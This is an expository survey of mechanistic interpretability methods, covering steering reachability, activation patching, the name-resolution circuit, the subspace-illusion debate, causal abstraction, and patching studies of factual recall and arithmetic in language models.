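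*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that steered activations are almost always unreachable, meaning that no prompt can produce them. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, which produce finitely many activation vectors in a continuous space. Steering shifts one of these vectors, and the result is reachable only if it exactly matches another. Similarly, if we marked a million points on a line and shifted one by a random distance, the probability of it landing exactly on another would be zero.

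The shift in a real experiment is not random, since researchers compute it from the model's own activations. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues write the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r' - (\tilde{r} + v(\Theta)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $r'$ is the activation from the other prompt, $\tilde{r}$ is the activation before the current shift, and $v(\Theta)$ is the steering vector, which depends on the weights $\Theta$. For common kinds of transformer, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. The paper rules out the first case by finding weights for which the distance is not zero. It then argues, using earlier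 work, that ordinary training from random starting weights preserves the result. Someone could choose a steering vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. At each position, their procedure tries every token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token for every steered activation. The tokens whose activations came closest usually spelled out the original prompt.

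The theorem concerns only exact matches. Adding a billionth to one coordinate would also produce an unreachable activation, but the model would behave the same way. To interpret an experiment, we need to know whether the edited activation is close enough to a real one for later layers to process it in the same way, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. In their search, though, the steered vectors were far from any that a single token could produce at that position. The proof also treats activations as continuous, whereas computers round them to a limited number of digits. A test with heavily rounded weights gave similar results, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

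### Predicting the effect of editing a prompt

A researcher can avoid unreachable activations by changing the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used prompt edits to evaluate several interpretability tools at the AI company Anthropic. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range of numbers the function returns. Only one of 30 did so when the parameters were called "a" and "b" instead, so the original names had misled the model.

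The researchers had an automated agent find thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations, and test possible causes by editing the prompts. They then had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. Opus was always given the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which writes a description of an activation).

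None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC of Opus and two other predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

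The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which were already visible in the conversation, but they seldom connected the two. The cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Looser clues appeared for 47 per cent of these edits and for 30 per cent of the edits that had no effect. Adding the clues to the prediction from the conversation alone improved the AUROC by 0.001.

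One failure resembles the case in which $z$ always equals $x$. A user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Changing a default setting in another tool's instructions showed that Gemma had copied the name from there. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor wrongly predicted that the default setting didn't matter. Without them, it had slightly favored the right answer.

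The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those cases are easier because the hidden concept appears in the activations but not in the prompt. In naturally occurring behaviour, the cause is usually one of many things already in the text. They also kept only behaviours with concrete causes that a prompt edit could test, so the tools might do better on questions about a model's hidden aims, which no simple edit could settle. In a post about the work, they still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

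The negative result applies to tools that read activations without changing them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor able to intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict.

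## Patching between matched prompts: agreement and coreference

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from a run of the same model on another prompt, so she doesn't have to decide what the new activation should look like. If she matches the two prompts well, the activations can differ for only a few reasons.

### Patching one activation

For example, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". ("Corrupted" is the customary label, though both are good English.) The score is then the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

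1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Suppose the score is 3.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the score is −3.0.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head at "cabinet", with the output saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the new score. Suppose it is 1.5.

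The recovery is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.5 - (-3.0)}{3.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 0.75.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. A head that works against the right answer can have a negative recovery.

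Recoveries for different components don't have to add up to 1. Replacing the vector at "key" before the first layer gives a recovery of exactly 1, because it turns one prompt into the other. The head that later moves the subject's number to "cabinet" might have a recovery of 0.75. Both recoveries measure the same information at different points on its route. Researchers often trace this route by patching the whole residual stream at each position and layer. The recovery at the subject falls in the layers where the recovery at the last token rises.

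### What the match removes, and what it hides

The two prompts differ in only one token. A component that responds to household objects or to prompt length has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it does almost nothing. This removes most of the confounds that arise when comparing sums with sentences. Any remaining effect must come from the difference between "key" and "keys".

Matching the prompts also hides some components the model needs. A head might help by marking "cabinet" as part of a prepositional phrase, which it would do identically in both runs. Its recovery would be 0 even if the model could not find the subject without it. The correct verb also changes with the subject, so a component that only promotes "are" can have a high recovery. Two prompts with the same correct answer avoid this problem, as a study of name resolution shows below.

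The direction of the patch also matters. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original is necessary. Suppose two heads send the subject's number to "cabinet", and a later neuron promotes "are" if *either* of them signals a plural. Patching one plural signal into the singular run is then enough to produce "are", but patching one singular signal into the plural run changes nothing, because the other head still signals a plural. If the neuron needed both signals, the results would be reversed. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component. The method of corrupting the prompt can also change the result.

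### Agreement in English and Spanish

In an earlier causal study of agreement, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) reported units that track grammatical number in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) then studied agreement in transformers using causal mediation analysis, a forerunner of activation patching. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, cite both as evidence that particular neurons affect agreement. They asked whether a model uses the same components for agreement in two languages.

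The experiments mainly used Gemma 2B and prompts in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. For example, "the executive that embarrassed" someone is followed by "has" or "have". In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the subject was enough to change the verb. At layer 13, an attention block moved the information to the last token, and MLP blocks at that position turned it into a preference for one verb. One head in layer 13 had by far the most influence, and another in layer 17 pushed towards the wrong verb.

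Most of the contribution from the MLP block in layer 13 came from a single neuron. It promotes plural verbs such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and singular ones such as "is" and "has" when its activation is negative. (Gemma's MLP blocks allow large negative activations, unlike the simpler kind described earlier.) Negative activations also promote a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the Spanish "continúan". The influential head in layer 13 appears to supply the neuron's input. The head's output raises the neuron's activation when the subject is plural and lowers it when the subject is singular.

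The Spanish prompts gave similar results, with the same main head and the same MLP block. A block in layer 17 contributed more than in English, partly through neurons that seem to be used for languages other than English.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction along which the head's outputs varied most across the English prompts and added it to the head's output on Spanish prompts. This changed the model's preferred verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found that languages with similar syntax share units for agreement. The Spanish result goes beyond overlap by showing that a signal found in English affects the model's choice of verb in Spanish.

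This result also contrasts with Xun's failure to change answers by pushing activations along a probe's direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà were less likely to push too weakly or in the wrong place, because patching had already shown that this head's output mattered and they chose the strength of the push on separate validation examples.

They found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. All three models come from one family, and the Spanish prompts follow the style of the English ones, so the shared circuit may not extend to other constructions or less closely related languages.

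### One axis in six models

The single-author preprint *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports that one direction controls agreement in each of six models, ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion).

The method looks for directions along which the activations vary from prompt to prompt and small changes affect the answer. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row of activations per prompt, after subtracting the average, and let $J$ hold the gradients of the score, which give the effect of a small change in each activation. The singular value decomposition of $HJ^\top$ ranks directions by both properties together. A feature with a large variance but no effect on the answer ranks low, which addresses one of the problems that Lampinen, Chan and Hermann raised.

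For agreement, one direction far outranked the rest in every model. Schiffman tested it in three ways: by keeping only the part of the activation that lies along it, by removing that part, and by flipping it. If $q$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average activation, flipping replaces $h$ with its mirror image:

$$\tilde{h} = h - 2\,[(h - \mu)\cdot q]\,q.$$

The flip resembles a patch from the other prompt in a minimal pair, but it changes only one direction and needs no second prompt. In the table, the AUROC is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a randomly chosen plural subject than after a randomly chosen singular one.

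| Model | Unedited | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman also applied the flip while the models generated text, whenever a form of "to be" was likely to come next. GPT-2 medium then continued a line from the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

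A model that had merely lost the subject's number should score about 0.5, but removing the axis brought every model well below that (fourth column). This is probably because the second noun in each prompt has the opposite number from the subject, so a model that followed "cabinets" instead of "key" would nearly always be wrong. This would also explain why the axis alone does better than the unedited model, since discarding everything else discards the misleading noun.

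The same feature of the prompts is a confound, because an axis for the number of the second noun would separate the prompts just as well. Schiffman addressed this with further prompts in which the two nouns vary independently. On those prompts the axis was both necessary and sufficient, unlike the direction of greatest variance or the direction that most directly separates the verbs' logits. But the axis was nearly the same as the average plural activation minus the average singular one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, so the more elaborate method gains little for a task this simple. Li and Kim built their grammaticality probes by the same kind of subtraction.

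A bigger limitation is that the axis lies near the end of each model, after the model has already found the subject. Schiffman chose the layer where flipping had the greatest effect, which was layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small, 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5, and the last layer in GPT-2 large and Gemma-2. Schiffman argues that the axis represents grammatical number in general, because the flip also produced errors with other verbs, such as "we has". Those errors are evidence that the axis isn't limited to four verb forms, but they are also consistent with a signal for "use a plural verb". Such a signal would be narrower than a representation of the subject's number, and finding it wouldn't show how the model worked out that number.

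### The circuit for repeated names

The name-resolution circuit covers more of the computation from prompt to answer. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the logits in GPT-2 small, using path patching. Ordinary patching lets a change spread through every later component. Path patching replaces a head's activation only along chosen connections, such as the one leading straight to the logits, while the other heads keep their original outputs. They took the replacement activations from prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated, so that no answer stands out.

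The circuit contains 26 attention heads of seven types. The table shows what each type does on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

| Type of head | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the first "and" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
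| Induction | second "John" | the first "and" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Copies a name if the name movers are missing |

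Three name movers had the largest positive effect on the answer and, on average, gave 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the heads' weight matrices. The name came out among the top five tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The two negative name movers did the reverse. The researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

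A head sets its attention weights by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. The researchers patched only the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). Without the normal signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to "John". The signal identifies both the name to avoid and that name's position, and the position part has the larger effect.

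The position seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So these heads mostly pass on where the repeated name is. Induction heads were already known for a different role, helping the model predict B after the sequence A B and then a second A. A description of a head based on one prompt family may therefore not hold for another.

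Backup heads make the circuit harder to identify. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Of the eight backups the researchers selected, four normally behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation. The remaining heads kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so matching the model's performance is not enough to show that a circuit is complete. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the logit differences of the two were then 3.09 apart,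 almost as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use.

It also explains only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The model assigned the correct name an average probability of 49 per cent, so about half the probability went to other tokens.

Schiffman looked for a comparable mechanism in the same six models, using pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. Flipping a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token made the models rank the wrong name higher almost every time. Yet removing that subspace left their rankings largely intact, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 1. So an edit can control an answer without changing anything the model depends on. AUROCs fell close to chance (0.53 to 0.69) only when Schiffman removed larger subspaces at both the repeated name and the last token. Most of the heads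 Wang and colleagues identified are also active at those two positions.

### From repeated names to pronouns

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small picks the name that occurs only once, it should make more errors when the correct name is repeated too. They tested passages in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives someone a bottle of milk, with a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted in between. The model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

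A reader who understood who was giving milk to whom would find both passages easy. The circuit is good evidence about how GPT-2 small avoids a repeated name, but this failure is a reason not to call it a coreference circuit.

In "Mary met John, and then he left", no name is repeated, so the model has to connect "he" with John by some other means, such as gender. It might still use the name movers at the end of the circuit, since they copy names in general and other heads could determine which name they copy.

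A minimal pair could test this. The correct completion of "Mary met John, and then he left. The person who left was" is "John", and changing "he" to "she" makes it "Mary". A researcher could patch the activations of each of the 26 heads from one prompt into the other. If patching the name movers recovered the answer and patching the duplicate-token heads did not, the tasks would share only their last step. Entity binding, or tracking which object or property belongs to which person, would need its own pairs. Researchers can use the circuit for repeated names to choose which heads to test, but not to predict the results.

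### The subspace illusion

So far, most of these patches have replaced a component's whole output. But the subject's number, or the position of a name, might occupy only one direction in it. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher changes only that part of B's activation:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds $v$ by training. It adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's outputs in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong, with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are

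$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x)$$

and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The third unit does all the work. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third unit at all. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their projections onto $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

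$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2, 0)$$

and the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5. A researcher would think she had found where the network stores its input. In fact, the disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two prompts, and the patch used it to switch on the dormant one.

MLP blocks have many directions that could contribute to this illusion. In GPT-2 small, each block uses a matrix to map 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the MLP block of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that block.

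The prompts came in pairs, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. The right answer is "Mary" in both, so a patch can't succeed by carrying the answer across. But if it carries the signal to avoid the second name into the prompt where Mary comes second, the model should choose "John".

They trained one direction in the MLP block and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names, where anything above 100 per cent means that the model now tends to prefer the wrong one. In the second and fifth rows, they removed the disconnected part of the direction. (The residual stream has no truly disconnected part, so there they removed whatever the name movers' queries ignore.)

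| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect when the disconnected part was removed, even though that part does nothing by itself. Patching the whole block made the model slightly *more* confident in the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Everything at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there.

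The tests used names, objects and templates that hadn't appeared in training, so the MLP result did not depend on particular wordings. The researchers could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which contain nothing learned about names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the method being criticized, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They say that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a patch that exploits this variation reveals a fact about the network.

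They also argue that the test would reject good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the input. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5.

This calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to (1, 0, 1), and the output is $2 \cdot 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, so the third unit passes. The illusory direction passes too. The network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects it leaves a multiple of the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The test can't tell such directions apart in a network this small, though it can in an MLP block with 768 outputs.

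No input produces (3, 2, 1), but this does not distinguish the illusory direction from the real one, because patching the third unit alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the real one.

Wu and colleagues have a better argument about the size of the effect in GPT-2 small. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also be trivial. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component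 that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it can't flip the answer on its own. The logit difference in these prompts typically starts at about 3.5, so halving it is a considerable shift.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what the researcher wants to know. A dormant pathway is a real discovery if she wants to know what a network *could* do. But the comparison with the whole MLP block matters more if she is studying how GPT-2 small handles ordinary prompts, because patching the block's complete activation did not push the model towards the wrong name. The two groups agree on where the position signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches to the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70 per cent of answers, while patches to the MLP block flipped 4 per cent.

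### Causal abstraction

Both groups were testing a hypothesis about an algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) developed causal abstraction, which makes this kind of test explicit. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and maps each variable to some part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activations in the network.

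For the name task, Wu and colleagues use a two-step algorithm that finds whether the repeated name is the first or second name in the sentence, then outputs the name in the other position. Suppose we run it on "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", but replace the result of the first step with the result from the prompt where Mary comes first. The algorithm now treats the second name as the repeated one and outputs "John". We then patch the matching activations in GPT-2 small and check whether the model also switches to "John".

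Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. At 100 per cent, the algorithm faithfully describes the network's behaviour under the interventions the researcher tried. The 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream is therefore decent but incomplete support for the two-step algorithm.

This measure can overlook small contributions. In layer 8, a direction trained on the output of any single head scored 0 per cent, even for the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. Together those two scored less than 20 per cent, although leaving them out of the full set lowered the score more than leaving out any others. Wu and colleagues conclude that the position signal is spread over many heads. That may be right, but the measure counts only changed answers, so a head that moves the logits halfway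 towards the wrong name also scores 0.

A high score can be uninformative for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in factual recall, where they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to support the algorithm "return the answer from the other prompt". Nearly any model fits that description somewhere near its output, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the model recalls facts.

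Distributed alignment search allows only linear mappings between variables and activations, but a model might store a variable in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction becomes trivial if researchers allow any mapping.

Almost every prompt produces a different activation, so an unrestricted mapping could act as a lookup table that identifies each prompt from its activation. Whenever the researcher swapped a variable, the mapping could return an activation that leads the network to the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm would then pass every test, whether or not the network implemented it. Pimentel and colleagues argue similarly that an unlimited probe can recover from an activation anything that follows from the prompt. A high score is therefore meaningful only if the mapping is restricted, and it supports the algorithm only as far as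 there is independent reason to think that the model stores the algorithm's variables in the way the restriction assumes.

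## Patching between matched prompts: factual recall and arithmetic

In the agreement and name tasks, the prompt contains everything the model needs, such as a plural subject to match or the name "Mary" to copy. In factual recall and arithmetic, the model has to use what it learned in training to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "Paris" after "France, whose capital," or "37" after "23 + 14 =". Patching has been fairly good at showing where in the network this happens, but how it happens has been much harder to work out, especially for addition.

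### Sums and facts on the same scale

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan compared the two families directly in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. Their main model was GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. The prompts in each pair used the same operation on different numbers, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and "What is the sum of 5 and 8?" They took the output of one MLP block or one layer's attention heads at one token in the first prompt and patched it into the second.

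Let $r$ be the answer to the first prompt (18) and $r'$ the answer to the second (13). If $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it, the indirect effect is

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right].$$

Suppose the patch raises the probability of "18" from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers that of "13" from 0.6 to 0.4. The two terms are 3 and 0.5, so the effect is 1.75. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0004 would also contribute 3, although the model would be barely closer to answering "18". The recovery score based on logits doesn't have this problem. Stolfo and his co-authors repeated the analysis with log probabilities and reached the same conclusions.

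For sums, patching had a large effect in the first MLP block at the two numbers, and at the last token in the attention heads of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20. For facts, the prompts differed in the subject of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", and the largest effects were in early MLP blocks at the subject. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) that came from the second half of the layers at the last token.

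| Prompts given to GPT-J | Share from late MLP blocks at the last token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different answers | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same answer | 4.4% |
| Number retrieval | 8.7% |
| Facts | 4.2% |

In the second row, the numbers change but the answer doesn't, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLP blocks then lose most of their share, which suggests that they carry the result rather than the numbers to be added. But the raw effects in these two rows are not comparable. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same, the formula reduces to $(x-1)^2/(2x)$, where $x$ is $P^*/P$, which is tiny for any modest change. A patch that cut the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 would score only 0.017. Shares are safer to compare because they measure each component relative to others scored in the same way.

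Number retrieval is a control for the type of answer. A typical prompt would be "Paul has 4 pens and 7 apples. How many pens does Paul have?" The prompt contains numbers and the answer is a number, but the model only has to find it. The late MLP blocks matter less here than in arithmetic, which suggests that they do more than promote number tokens.

One remaining difference is that a retrieval question contains its answer, while a sum usually doesn't. The factual prompts don't contain their answers either, but those answers aren't numbers. A prompt such as "The number of legs on a spider is" would meet both requirements, since the model must supply a number that isn't in the prompt, without calculating it.

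Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 numbers that layer 19's MLP block adds to the residual stream by their effect on the answer, and compared the top 400 for each task. (They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are the block's outputs, not the MLP neurons inside it.) Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50 per cent of their top 400. Each kind of sum shared 22 or 23 per cent with number retrieval, and 9 to 10 per cent with factual recall, which is about the 9.8 per cent expected from two random rankings.

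The overlap between the two kinds of sum is good evidence against the idea that the block responds only to digits. The result for facts is harder to interpret. Stolfo and his co-authors take it as support for distinct circuits, but point out that overlap does not measure how large each effect is. The overlap is also computed in the layer that matters most for sums, while the main effect for facts is much earlier and at a different token.

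They also fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, on problems with three numbers. Its accuracy reached about 40 per cent, and the share of the late MLP blocks rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. This is a useful version of the incapable-model baseline because these blocks became more important as the model learned the task. But their share for prompts with the same answer also rose, from 6.7 to 13.6 per cent, so not all of the increase can be specific to the result.

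### What later work kept and changed

These are old models, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found the same broad structure in Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLP blocks from about the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. Keeping this circuit and replacing everything else with average activations preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance by the paper's measure.

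Later work on GPT-J explains a detail in the original results. When the answer changed, MLP layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect at the last token, but when only the numbers changed, layers 14 to 18 did. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, conclude that layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers into a sum and that layers from 19 onwards turn the sum into an answer. The agreement about layer 19 is encouraging because the two teams used different methods and prompts.

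The idea of a single arithmetic circuit has less support. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45 per cent of the MLP neurons that matter most for an operator are unique to that operator, so Nikankin and colleagues treat addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits when they study individual neurons.

### Tracing a fact

The early peak for facts agrees with a hypothesis that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022. They used a form of patching called causal tracing, in which the clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", they would add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Eiffel Tower" to make "Paris" unlikely. They would then restore the clean activations at one position, in one layer or a window of neighbouring layers, and measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

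For MLP blocks, the recovery was concentrated in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve the fact.

Geva and colleagues (2023) extended this into a three-step account, partly by blocking attention between chosen positions. First, early MLP blocks add many attributes of the Eiffel Tower, such as its city and builder, to the vector at "Tower". Second, information about the relation, "is in", moves to the last token. Third, attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute, "Paris", from the vector at "Tower". On this account, the model retrieves facts about the subject before using the relation. Addition can't follow the same order, because the model has to bring both numbers together before finding their sum.

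Some of the evidence for this localization depends on how the researcher alters the subject of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". With a window of five layers, the patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise, but the peak was barely noticeable when they replaced the subject. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

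The choice of score also affected the results. The next table gives the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens.

| How the subject was corrupted | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The claim that the last token is special looks strong in the top-left cell, but in the bottom-right cell the middle tokens matter more. This is partly because probability exaggerates differences between effects. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run, raising its logit by 2 increases the probability to 0.07, while raising it by 4 increases the probability to 0.36, so doubling the logit increase makes the increase in probability nearly six times as large.

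Patching a window of layers together also produces a larger peak than patching the layers separately and adding up the results. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. With other corruptions and scores, the gap was typically at least 20 per cent. Restoring several layers together may stop corrupted information from getting in between them, or the layers may do something jointly that none can do alone. In either case, the peak is a result for the whole window, not for its central layer. The peak at layer 15 was fairly weak when single layers were patched.

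Zhang and Nanda prefer replacing the subject to adding noise, and they prefer measuring logit differences. Their argument against noise is convincing. The model never encounters noisy vectors in training, so noise may disrupt more than its recall of the fact. They found signs of this in GPT-2 small's circuit for repeated names. When they added noise to the repeated name, the name mover heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, instead of attending mainly to the correct one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference. When they replaced the name instead, the name movers behaved normally, and restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full difference.

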